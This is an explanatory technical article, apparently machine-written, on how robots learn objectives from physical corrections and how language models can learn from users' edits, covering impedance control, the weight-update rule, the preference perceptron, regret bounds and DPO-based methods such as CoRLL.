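# Learning from User Edits to AI-Written Text, and What Robots That Learn from Physical Corrections Can Teach

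## What does it mean to learn from a correction?

Learning from corrections is a family of machine learning methods in which a system improves by observing how people change what it is doing or has produced. In robotics, a correction is often a push on a moving arm. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and writing assistants, it is usually an edit to a text.

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical push. A robot arm is carrying a person's coffee mug too high as it moves it from a cabinet to a table. The person knows the mug would break if it fell from there, and pushes the arm down. For a typical edit, suppose someone asks a writing assistant for an email to an old friend. The draft opens with "I hope this message finds you well" and ends with "Please do not hesitate to contact me." The person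 changes the first line to "How's the new flat?" and the last to "Call me", and sends the email.

Both people have dealt with the problem in front of them. It remains to decide what the machine should do differently afterwards, if anything.

### Disturbance or evidence

For a long time the usual answer in robotics was that nothing should change. The most common way to make a robot safe to touch is impedance control, which Hogan (1985) set out in *Impedance Control*. Hogan's starting point was that a robot arm at work is never an isolated system, because it touches and moves other things. A controller that commands only position, or only force, is therefore inadequate. It must also govern how the arm moves in response to contact. In a simplified version that Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) used in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the motors apply the torque

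u = K(q_plan − q) + B(v_plan − v)

where q and v are the actual positions and velocities of the joints, and q_plan and v_plan are the planned ones. The first term acts like a spring between the arm and its plan, with stiffness K, and the second acts like a damper. A push stretches the spring and the arm gives way. Once the person lets go, the spring pulls the arm back to its planned path. The mug rises again, and the person has to keep pressing until the task is over. Other safe responses, such as stopping on contact or going limp, have the same limitation: the original plan survives the push.

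Losey and colleagues call this treating the push as a disturbance. They instead treat the push as evidence about the right objective. People usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. The robot planned the best path according to its objective, so if the path is wrong, the objective is probably wrong too.

An objective here is what the person wants, written as a reward function, which is a formula that scores behaviours or texts so that better ones score higher. The formula usually works through features. A feature is a measurable property that the objective may weigh, such as the mug's height above the table or the length of an email. In the robot's case the reward of a path ξ is a weighted sum:

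R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Each Φ is the total of one feature along the path, and each θ is the weight the person gives it. The person knows the weights, but the robot has to estimate them. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used the same form for tasks like driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade off one desirable feature against another.

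Losey and colleagues compared the two views in a study of ten people using a seven-joint arm, who had to make the robot keep a cup upright, carry it lower, or keep it away from a laptop. When the robot updated its weights after each push, people used less force, spent less time pushing, and got paths closer to the target than under impedance control. They rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 under impedance control, though they found it no more predictable. The experimenters had chosen the objective and shown everyone the desired path beforehand, so the study is good evidence that people can convey a known objective by pushing, but weaker evidence that a robot can infer a wish nobody has stated.

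A robot could also learn from a push more crudely, by keeping the new path. Losey and colleagues tested this with a simulated person who did not want the robot to carry coffee over a laptop. One robot adopted each bent path as its new plan, so each push fixed only a local stretch. The other used the bent paths to update its weights and then replanned the whole route. This second robot learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections, and overall needed fewer corrections and less effort from the person. An objective also carries over to new situations, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to another.

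This is the difference between copying a behaviour and inferring the objective behind it. Inferring the objective is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to do the reverse and extract the reward function from observed behaviour. They wanted the reward function because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

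An assistant that copied the email edit would put "Call me" at the end of the next message too, even one to the user's manager. The better lesson is something like "informal with friends, no stock phrases", and it must specify that this applies to friends. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built this dependence on context into their experiments. They simulated a user by instructing a language model to edit drafts like someone who prefers short messages with no closing for friends, and a professional greeting and closing for superiors.

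### What an edit records

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) represents each user edit as a record of three parts, (x, y, y′). The context x is the request plus whatever else the assistant can read, such as the open document or the user's calendar. The draft y is the model's response, and the revision y′ is the version the user keeps. If the user changes nothing, y′ = y and the record is an empty edit. The edit cost is the amount of editing, usually measured as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns y into y′, where tokens are words or pieces of words.

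A correction differs from a demonstration in that it begins with an existing draft. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a demonstration as a single behaviour, and a correction as a behaviour together with a change to it. A record of edits to an email therefore includes what the user could have kept but chose to replace, which is missing from the finished email.

Most work on fitting language models to human wishes has used comparisons rather than corrections. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors for this. A contractor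 ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

These contractors judged answers to other people's requests, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that a labeler could misunderstand what the user meant. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. An edit comes from the person who needs the text, as part of their own work, and nobody has to pay for it. Misra and colleagues conclude that edits should be reasonably good, since the user has a stake in the result. That is plausible, but someone in a hurry may stop editing once an email is good enough to send.

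In a standard RLHF comparison the model writes both answers, but in an edit record it writes only the draft, which a person then revises. The revision can therefore contain things the model would hardly ever have written, like the question about the flat, while most of its other words may match the draft exactly. Methods designed for two independent samples from one model may not suit such pairs, and Misra and colleagues had to redo part of the theory.

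Finally, the user gives no reason for an edit. Gao and colleagues describe edits as implicit feedback, open to "diverse interpretations". Rankings lack reasons too, and unlike edits, they don't show where the problem was. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback on generated text by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a Portuguese sentence praising Portuguese food that is machine-translated as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." A rater might give the translation a score of 0.7, which doesn't show what is wrong. An editor would change "worst" to "best" and "are" to "is", which shows where both faults are. But each edit replaces a single word, so the record doesn't show that the first reverses the meaning while the second only fixes the grammar.

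### From an edit to a training signal

A method can learn from an edit record only if it assumes some link between the revision and the objective. A mild assumption is that the revision is better than the draft, though perhaps not the best text possible. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, make the same assumption about robot corrections. They took 876 corrections from 120 people and treated each corrected path as preferable to the one it replaced. These pairs were especially useful for inferring the person's goal. *UPSHIFT* (2026) makes a weaker assumption about feedback in conversations with a model, that a user's interventions raise satisfaction with the next response on average. Any single intervention may fail or may just move the task along.

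The Bradley-Terry model turns "better" into a probability. If r(x, y) is the reward of text y in context x, then the probability that a person prefers y′ to y is

P(y′ ≻ y | x) = exp(r(x, y′)) / (exp(r(x, y′)) + exp(r(x, y)))

The larger the lead in reward, the more reliably people choose the better text. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so the formula shortens to σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)), where σ is the logistic function.

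*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon et al., 2020) multiplies the rewards by a rationality coefficient, a number for how reliably a person's choices follow the objective. At zero the person chooses at random, and at very high values the person almost always picks the better option. The paper models pushes the same way, except that a person who pushes a robot chooses among all possible pushes, while a comparison has only two options. An edit is like a push in this respect, because the user could have written almost anything. A method that treats the edit as a choice between y and y′ ignores all the other revisions the user could have made.

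Whether real edits follow the Bradley-Terry model is an open question. Misra and colleagues show that they do if, whenever y′ is k times as probable as y under the ideal model for the task, people turn y into y′ k times as often as they turn y′ into y. Under this condition, the reward of a text is its expected edit cost with the sign reversed. The condition is an assumption, and their experiments could not show that people meet it because they used simulated users.

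The simplest way to train on edits does without comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model to reproduce given texts, here the users' revisions. Writing π(y′ | x) for the probability that the model gives to revision y′ in context x, SFT maximises the average over all n records:

(1/n) Σ log π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)

This makes the revisions more probable. The formula doesn't include the draft, so SFT learns equally from the words the user wrote and those the user left alone. It also treats each revision as a good target, which is a problem if the user fixed only part of what was wrong.

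Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses both texts. RLHF looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from its starting version, π₀. The best such model has a known form: it gives each text a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where a larger β keeps it closer to the start. (This β is not the rationality coefficient, although papers often use the same letter for both.) Rafailov and colleagues solve that expression for the reward and get

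r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

In the Bradley-Terry model the last term cancels, since both texts share the same context. The rest, call it r̂(x, y), depends only on the two versions of the model, so there is no need to train a separate reward model. For edits, DPO maximises

(1/n) Σ log σ(r̂(xᵢ, y′ᵢ) − r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ))

This makes the revision more probable relative to the draft than it was under the starting model. The update is larger for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Any words the two texts share before the first change cancel out, so the model learns from the edit and the text after it. How well either method works on edits depends on the users and the task.

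### Noise, ambiguity and surface learning

Three difficulties make it hard to infer a person's objective from a correction. One is noise, which means that part of the correction may be accidental or careless. Someone who pushes a robot arm towards the table may also accidentally tilt the cup it is holding, and a robot that learns from the whole movement will infer that the person wants the cup tilted. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. Writers likewise introduce typos, delete sentences they meant to keep, or make edits that go against their usual preferences.

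Edits would still be ambiguous even if every change were deliberate. The new first line of the email might mean that the user likes short openings, dislikes stock phrases, wants to sound informal, or wants to ask about the flat. The edit fits all of these explanations, but they lead to different drafts next time. Behaviour in general has the same problem, so Ng and Russell began by describing all the reward functions that could explain a given way of acting.

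Surface learning happens when a model learns the visible change but not the reason for it. Suppose a user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in a drafted invitation because the calendar shows the meeting has moved. The model should learn to check the calendar, but training on the original and edited invitations may only make it slightly more likely to write "Thursday".

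## How does a robot turn a push into a new objective?

A robot arm faces a simpler version of this problem. The visible change is a dip in its path, and the reason for the dip is a set of weights on a few known features. Bajcsy and colleagues showed in 2017 how an arm can infer the weights from the dip while it is still moving. The same four researchers, with Losey as first author, published a fuller account in 2021. They began with an exact statement of the problem. No computer can solve that version in the fraction of a second available, so they replaced its hard parts with approximations, most of which discard information that a push could reveal.

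### The exact problem

The reward at each moment is

r = θ·φ(x) − λ‖u_h‖²

The state x lists the positions and velocities of the joints, and φ(x) lists the features at that moment, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The product θ·φ(x) is the weighted sum θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … The second term penalizes human effort, where u_h is the torque the push adds at the joints and λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, a robot could score well by letting the person steer it through the whole task. Losey and colleagues note that effort could have been another feature, but they wrote it separately to stress that the robot should not rely on human guidance.

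If the robot knew θ, it would only have to plan, but θ differs from person to person, and even for one person from day to day. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the decision-maker has to infer a hidden part of the situation from observations. Here θ is hidden and the pushes are the observations. The robot keeps a belief, a probability for every possible θ, and revises it after each push. Pushes are unusual observations because they also move the arm and reduce the reward.

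To revise its belief, the robot needs to know how probable each push would be under each possible objective. The noisily rational model supplies this:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) = exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ)) / ∫ exp(Q(x, u_r + ũ; θ)) dũ

Here u_r is the torque from the robot's motors. Q is the total reward from now until the end of the task if the person pushes this way now and the robot acts perfectly afterwards. The integral runs over all the pushes ũ that the person could have made. Under this model, people tend to choose pushes that lead to good outcomes, but sometimes choose worse ones. The formula has no separate rationality coefficient, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

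Impedance control fits into the same framework. A robot that treats pushes as disturbances in effect assumes that the probability of a push doesn't depend on what the person wants. A push then carries no information about θ, so the robot's belief about θ never changes.

For a seven-joint arm, the state of the POMDP has 14 numbers for positions and velocities, plus one for each feature weight. Losey and colleagues note that recent solvers could not find an exact solution within a second for a toy problem whose state had four numbers.

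### Making it fast enough

The first approximation is to assume that the robot will learn the true θ at the next time step. A POMDP simplified this way is called a QMDP. It splits the problem into choosing the best action under the current belief and updating the belief when a push arrives. The drawback is that the robot never acts to gather information. A robot that solved the full problem might move the mug slightly lower to see whether the person objected, but this one waits for a push. It also plans as if no one were there to help, which the researchers wanted.

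Next, the robot replaces its belief with the single most probable θ, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. This discards the information about how sure it was, so if "keep the mug low" is only slightly more probable than "keep the mug away from me", the robot will still plan as though the first were certain.

The third approximation replaces decisions at every possible state with a choice among whole paths. The robot finds the path ξ_r with the highest reward θ·Φ(ξ) under its current estimate, where Φ(ξ) lists the feature totals along the path. It then follows that path with an ordinary impedance controller, so the arm still gives way safely when someone pushes it. When that happens, the robot estimates which complete path the person was pushing towards, rather than the value of the torque at that instant. Losey and colleagues call this path the intended trajectory, ξ_h.

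### From a push to an intended trajectory

A push happens at one moment and in one place, so the robot has to construct the rest of the intended trajectory. *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017) introduced a way to do this so that people would not have to push continually against an impedance controller. The robot bends the next stretch of its planned path in the direction of the push, then rejoins the old plan. The bent stretch starts and ends with the same position and speed as the original, so the motor force does not jump at the joins. In between, its shape balances yielding to the push against keeping jerk low, as people's own reaching movements do. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. In a test on a haptic device, people used less force and performed better with this method than with impedance control alone.

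Losey and colleagues use a compact version of the idea:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

The path is a list of waypoints. U_h holds the push at the current time and zeros at all other times, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each waypoint to its neighbours, so A⁻¹ spreads the push along the path. Without those links, only one waypoint would move, leaving a spike. Bajcsy and colleagues based A on acceleration, and Losey and colleagues later switched to velocity. In the velocity version, if the path has five waypoints between a fixed start and a fixed end, a push that lowers the middle waypoint by 3 cm also lowers the two beside it by 2 cm and the outer two by 1 cm.

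The person supplied only the force, and the formula determined this shape. Someone who pushes the mug down midway along the path may want it low the whole way, but the intended trajectory will still rise at both ends. The robot can partly recover from this error because the next step uses only the feature totals of the two paths.

### Deriving the update

The robot can now restate the noisily rational model for paths:

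P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The distance between the two paths is a proxy for effort, since a harder push bends the path further. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get a probability, the robot would have to divide by the total over every path the person might have intended, which it cannot compute in time.

Laplace's method avoids the computation by replacing the function inside the integral with a bell curve centred on the planned path. This gives

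P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − θ·Φ(ξ_r) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

An exact calculation would in effect compare the intended trajectory with an average of all the paths the person might have asked for, while the approximation compares it only with the planned path. The two give similar results when λ is large, because people then correct sparingly and most of the paths they might ask for lie near the plan.

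Two further assumptions turn this into a rule for updating θ. One is that pushes are independent of one another once θ is fixed, so that their log-probabilities simply add up. This is wrong for someone who pushes too far and then pushes back. The other is a prior, a bell curve of variance α around the starting estimate θ₀, which makes large departures from that estimate less probable. The MAP estimate is then the θ that maximises

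Σ [θ·Φ(ξ_h) − θ·Φ(ξ_r) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over all pushes so far. The effort term does not contain θ. It changes the score of every candidate objective by the same amount, so it has no influence on which one wins, and it drops out. The strength of a push still matters, because a harder push produces a larger difference between Φ(ξ_h) and Φ(ξ_r).

At the maximum the derivative with respect to θ is zero, which gives θ = θ₀ + α Σ (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)). Each new push adds one term to the sum, so the robot only has to compute

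θ_new = θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The robot raises the weight of a feature if the intended trajectory has more of it than the planned one, and lowers the weight if it has less. Researchers had already arrived at the same rule in a different way in coactive learning, where a person improves on the machine's output without having to supply the best one.

Because the derivation makes each push's score linear in θ, a push never indicates that a weight is already high enough. The weight stops changing only when the person stops pushing, because the intended and planned paths are then the same. Since α stays constant, a push moves the weights by the same amount whether it comes first or tenth. A robot that kept a proper belief about the weights would usually become more certain as evidence built up, so later pushes would change its estimate less.

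The rule also makes no use of the time before a push, when the person watched and chose not to intervene. In their 2026 study of robot corrections, Wang and Fitzgerald tried to use this period. In one version, they assumed that the person's opinion of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until the person steps in, and they trained a model to rank earlier moments above later ones. This helped the model predict when people would intervene.

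### A worked example

Suppose a robot carries a mug and weighs two features, each totalled along the path. One is the mug's height above the table, and the other is the detour, meaning the extra length compared with a straight line. The weights start at 0 for height and −1 for detour, so the robot plans a straight route with height 3 and detour 0. A person pushes the mug down, and the intended trajectory has height 2 and detour 0.4. With α = 0.5, the new weights are

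height: 0 + 0.5 × (2 − 3) = −0.5

detour: −1 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0) = −0.8

The robot then replans. A real arm searches through a continuous range of paths, but suppose this one has only four to choose from:

| Route | Height | Detour | Reward under old weights | Reward under new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 |
| Intended trajectory | 2 | 0.4 | −0.40 | −1.32 |
| Low throughout | 1 | 0.8 | −0.80 | −1.14 |
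| Just above the table | 0.5 | 1.6 | −1.60 | −1.53 |

The robot now takes the route that stays low throughout, which is lower than the path the person pushed it towards. If the person is happy with that route, they stop pushing and the robot stops learning.

The weight on detours also changed, although the person may have had no view about them. In this example every lower route is longer, so pushing the mug down also lengthened its path. Losey and colleagues avoided this side effect in their early experiments by having the robot learn only one weight. For tasks with several unknown weights, they also tested a rule that updates the weight on one feature at a time.

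The result depends heavily on α. With α = 0.1, the same push would change the weights only to −0.1 and −0.96, and the robot would still choose the straight route. The person would see no change in the plan after three identical pushes, then a sudden switch to the low route after the fourth.

A large α has its own risk, which is that one push may overshoot. Losey (2025), in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, gives a condition under which a step of this kind brings the learned weights closer to the true ones, θ*. He derived it for the weights of a control policy, but the algebra is the same here. Writing D for Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r), the condition is

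α‖D‖² < 2(θ* − θ)·D

The right-hand side is positive only if the change in features points roughly towards the true weights. Suppose the true weights in the example are −0.6 for height and −1 for detour. The left side is then 0.58 and the right side 1.2, so the push helps, and the distance to the true weights falls from 0.6 to about 0.22. With α above roughly 1.03, the same push would leave the robot further from the true weights than before. A robot cannot check the condition, since it does not know θ*. But the formula shows that α has to be smaller when a push points less accurately towards the true weights, which is why noisy pushes call for small steps.

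On a real arm, the whole cycle repeats at every time step in which someone pushes. The robot measures the force, constructs the intended trajectory, updates the weights and replans. Losey and colleagues replan the path from its original starting point rather than from the arm's current position. If each new plan began there, the spring in the impedance controller would never stretch and the person would feel no resistance. People use that resistance to sense where the robot is trying to go and whether it needs another push.

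### How much do the approximations cost?

Losey and colleagues tested this in a simulation small enough to compute a fuller solution. A point robot carried a cup across a two-dimensional world, and a simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table. One robot used the update rule. Another kept a full belief over only two possible objectives and began with a 10% probability on the correct one. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with the ideal path. When the simulated person followed the noisily rational model, normalised regret was 0.62 for the update rule and 0.55 for the full belief. Both robots did far better than one using impedance control.

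The results were similar in the main version of the test, where the simulated person did not follow the model and instead guided the robot back to the desired path whenever it strayed too far. The comparison covers only part of the simplification, though. The robot with the full belief solved the QMDP too, so the test does not show how much a robot would gain by acting to find out what the person wants. The test also used only two objectives, so it shows little about cases where many objectives fit the same push.

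### Learning compared with deforming the path

Once the robot has an intended trajectory, it could just follow it, as in Losey and O'Malley's deformation method. The simulation with the coffee and the laptop compares this method with learning. Both robots started with a straight path that crossed the laptop. The simulated person again guided the robot back whenever its error passed a fixed limit, and both robots used the same formula to spread each correction along the path. The only difference was that one robot followed the resulting trajectory, while the other learned from it.

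The learning robot used each bent path only to update its weights, and it needed four corrections. Losey and colleagues show that the deforming robot's path kept changing across seven corrections.

Deforming the path takes more corrections than changing a weight because a push near the left edge of the laptop hardly moves the waypoints further along, so the person has to wait until the robot goes wrong there too and push again. A weight applies wherever its feature is present, so the first push lowers the robot's rating of every path over the laptop, including parts the robot has not reached yet.

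The simulation favours learning in one respect, since the robot already had a feature for the laptop and only had to learn its weight. If a person wanted the robot to avoid something it had no feature for, a deforming robot would at least bend its path as pushed, while a learning robot might attribute the push to the wrong feature. The evidence that learning beats deforming also comes only from simulation. With real people, Losey and colleagues compared learning to impedance control and to another version of learning, but not to deforming.

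### Testing the method on people

The study that compared learning with impedance control used a Kinova JACO2 arm. The participants were five men and five women aged 18 to 34 from the University of California, Berkeley. All had technical backgrounds, but none had used this robot before. Each participant worked with both versions of the robot, and the researchers varied the order to cancel out practice effects.

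After a practice task, participants did the upright-cup, low-cup and laptop tasks twice with each robot. Each movement took 15 seconds. The instructions were to get the robot to follow the desired path with as little pushing as possible.

Bajcsy and colleagues found that force, pushing time and task cost all fell, each with a p-value below 0.0001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Task cost measured how far the relevant feature was from its ideal value. The tests used 120 attempts by only ten people, who may not be typical of those who would use a robot at home.

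In the questionnaire, the rating for collaboration rose from 1.80 under impedance control to 4.80 with learning, and the rating for how little effort the robot required rose from 1.25 to 5.10. The rating for understanding rose from 1.70 to 5.10, but the size of that gap is not surprising, because one of the statements behind the score was "The robot learned from my corrections", which was plainly false of a robot under impedance control.

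Predictability was the exception. Participants rated how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response to corrections at an average of 4.90 for impedance control and 4.70 for learning, a difference well within chance. Their ratings of whether its responses were surprising did not differ significantly either. One participant said the learning robot would "quickly figure out what I cared about". Another said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode and then do things correctly".

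The second comment fits how replanning works. As in the example with α = 0.1, pushes can gradually change a weight without changing the best route, until one more push changes the whole path. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, people may find it hard to judge from a robot's movements what it has learned, because a push that seemed to do nothing may have changed the weights.

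The tasks were also easier than most real ones. The researchers chose the objectives and gave the robot exactly the feature it needed, so it had only one weight to learn. The robot only had to finish the current task correctly. Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when it should apply a learned objective to a new task.

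## Does the robot's update rule apply to edited text?

The rule that updates a robot's weights requires an output, a version that a person prefers, and features that a program can measure on both. It doesn't refer to arms or forces. An edit record already contains the two versions, so only the features are missing.

Suppose an email assistant scores its drafts for brevity, directness and formality, each from 0 to 1. It writes "I was wondering whether it might be possible for you to send the report by Friday", and the user changes this to "Please send the report by Friday." The revision raises brevity by 0.3 and directness by 0.4, and leaves formality unchanged. With α = 0.5, the robot's rule changes the weights by

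brevity: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

directness: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

formality: 0.5 × 0 = 0

If the weights started at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, they are now 0.25, 0.30 and 0.5. For the next email, the assistant has two candidate drafts:

| Draft | Brevity | Directness | Formality | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Plain | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

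The assistant now chooses the plain draft, which is less formal, even though the user's edit did not change the formality. The weight on formality is the same as before, but the other two weights have grown, so formality counts for less in the comparison.

### The preference perceptron

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced the rule as part of coactive learning. One of its examples was a person who corrects a machine translation. The others were a person who clicks on the second and fourth search results, and one who rents a different film from the one offered.

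In each round the system sees a context x and presents the output y with the highest score w·φ(x, y), where φ lists the features and w the weights. The user returns an improved output ȳ, and the system sets

w_new = w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

This is the preference perceptron, which is the robot's rule with a step size of 1. Its weights start at zero, so a different step size would only multiply them all by the same number, which doesn't affect which output scores highest. The step size matters for the robot and the email assistant because their weights start at nonzero values.

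Losey and colleagues point out that the two rules are identical if the intended trajectory is the robot's own path with one corrected waypoint. Their method also spreads the push to the other waypoints. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the same rule differently, by treating the correction as the right answer in a classification problem and taking the derivative of an upper bound on the error.

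The two derivations differ in how much they assume about the person. To derive the robot's rule, Losey and colleagues started from the noisily rational model and made several approximations. The analysis of the preference perceptron requires no probability model of the user, only a measure of how much the corrections help.

### How good does a correction have to be?

Let R* be the user's true objective, which the system never sees, and let y* be the best possible output. A correction is α-informative with slack ξ if

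R*(x, ȳ) − R*(x, y) ≥ α(R*(x, y*) − R*(x, y)) − ξ

From here on, α is the share of the possible improvement that the user achieves, not the step size. It is above 0 and at most 1. If a draft is worth 4 points and the best text 10, then α = 0.5 requires a revision worth at least 7. The slack makes up any shortfall. A revision worth 6 needs a slack of 1, and one that makes the draft worse, at 3 points, needs a slack of 4.

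With enough slack, any correction fits the definition. The definition measures the quality of feedback, and the learner doesn't need to know α. In a weaker version, the inequality has to hold only on average over the edits the user might make, so some edits can be mistakes.

In *Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) describe the user as choosing the best option from a limited set the user has put together. This fits editing reasonably well, since a writer compares the few wordings that come to mind.

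They also checked whether ordinary behaviour yields improvements, using records of 16 students who had answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result a student clicked to the top of the list, then used five assessors' judgments to compare the new ranking with the original. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the rest, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, which corresponds to an empty edit. The clicks remained accurate when students received Google's top ten in reverse order. But a click takes much less effort than an edit, so these rates may not hold for writing.

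### The regret bound

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, extended the theory from weighted features to any scoring function h, including a neural network. Their theorem concerns the average regret over T rounds:

Regret(T) = (1/T) Σ (R*(xₜ, yₜ*) − R*(xₜ, yₜ))

The system learns h from pairs of a draft and a revision. If h scores the draft at least as high as the revision, the loss on that pair is R*(x, ȳ) − R*(x, y), which is the improvement that h failed to predict. If h scores the revision higher, the loss has the opposite sign. Writing L(T) for the total loss over T rounds, the theorem is

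Regret(T) ≤ (1/αT) Σ ξₜ + L(T)/(αT)

The proof has two steps. Rearranging the definition of α-informative feedback gives, for every round,

R*(x, y*) − R*(x, y) ≤ (R*(x, ȳ) − R*(x, y) + ξ)/α

After averaging this over T rounds, the right side contains the theorem's slack term and the average improvement divided by α. The second step uses the fact that the system presented y because it had the highest score of all possible outputs. The revision therefore cannot have scored higher, so the loss in each round is exactly R*(x, ȳ) − R*(x, y). These improvements add up to L(T), which completes the proof.

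The proof is short because the hard part is inside L(T), the total improvement that users made. By the theorem, regret disappears, apart from slack, if users find less and less to improve. Whether they do depends on how well the system learns from pairs.

Shivaswamy and Joachims proved in 2012 that L(T) grows no faster than the square root of T for the preference perceptron. Let B be the maximum length of a feature vector and w* the true weights.

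- Each update adds at most 4B² to the squared length of w. The difference in features is at most 2B long, and it never points along the current weights, because those weights scored the draft at least as high as the revision. After T rounds, the length of w is at most 2B√T.
- Each update adds R*(x, ȳ) − R*(x, y) to the product w·w*, so after T rounds that product equals L(T).

The inner product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so L(T) ≤ 2B‖w*‖√T. Without slack, regret is therefore at most 2B‖w*‖/(α√T), which approaches zero as T grows. Tucker and colleagues do not expect a comparable formula for a large neural network, so for a language model the theorem can guide design but does not guarantee that regret will fall this way.

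Suppose B and ‖w*‖ are both 1, so that regret in a single round can be at most 2. The bound then gives the following:

| α | Bound after 400 corrections | Corrections needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 40,000 |

If users achieve a tenth of the possible improvement instead of all of it, the system may need a hundred times as many corrections. Slack can be a bigger problem. An average slack of 0.02 adds 0.02 to the bound when α = 1 but 0.2 when α = 0.1, and further corrections don't reduce the amount added.

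These are worst cases. In a simulated web search, Shivaswamy and Joachims found that regret differed by much less than a factor of ten between α = 1 and α = 0.1, because the simulated users often did better than the minimum. But when a simulated film viewer always returned the worst film that still met the condition, regret fell much faster with a high α than with a low one.

The linear bound doesn't depend on the number of features or possible outputs, which is encouraging for text, where the possible outputs are enormous in number. A system that learns from comparisons between its own outputs can need far more rounds, because it has to find good outputs by trial. A system can also wait and update only after every k corrections. This multiplies the bound by √k, so batches of 25 would make it five times as large.

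Even with perfect corrections, no coactive method can guarantee that regret shrinks faster than 1/√T. In the example that proves this, every context depends on a different weight, so nothing the system learns in one round helps in the next. A writer with unrelated tastes for every kind of document would come close to that case.

### From checkout robots to language models

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, used the preference perceptron to teach a Baxter robot how to move groceries at a checkout, for instance to keep a knife away from people. The user could click on a better path in a ranked list or move the robot's arm by hand to correct one waypoint.

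An expert rated 1,300 paths, and the researchers compared each program's rankings with those ratings. On a scale where 1 is best, the path ranked first scored 0.89 on average with the preference perceptron and 0.57 with hand-coded rules. A rival method that treated each correction as the best possible path scored 0.45, which the researchers attribute to the contradictory examples it accumulated. Supervised fine-tuning also treats each revision as the best possible text, but the rival method differed in other ways too, so the gap in scores doesn't isolate the effect of that assumption.

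In a small study, five people trained the robot on ten tasks until they were satisfied. On average, each task took 5.5 minutes, with about three clicks and two corrections by hand.

Soon afterwards, Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen (2015) applied coactive learning to text, using translators' corrections, in *A Coactive Learning View of Online Structured Prediction in Statistical Machine Translation*. The system could not have produced most professional reference translations, which made them hard to learn from. Sokolov and colleagues argued for using light edits instead, which are also cheaper.

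For large language models, Tucker and colleagues introduced an algorithm called CoRLL in 2024. It repeats the following cycle:

1. The model samples k drafts for a prompt and presents the one with the highest implicit reward, the quantity r̂ from direct preference optimization.
2. The user returns a revision, and the pair joins the training data.
3. When a batch of pairs is ready, usually 64, the model takes one DPO step, and the updated model writes the next drafts.

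CoRLL scores a text using the probabilities that the model and its starting version give it, not a list of features. It takes a DPO step instead of adding feature differences.

### What the CoRLL experiments found

The two main tests used Llama 2 models, which are far weaker than current ones. A model with 7 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts in up to 50 tokens, and one with 13 billion answered requests in up to 100 tokens.

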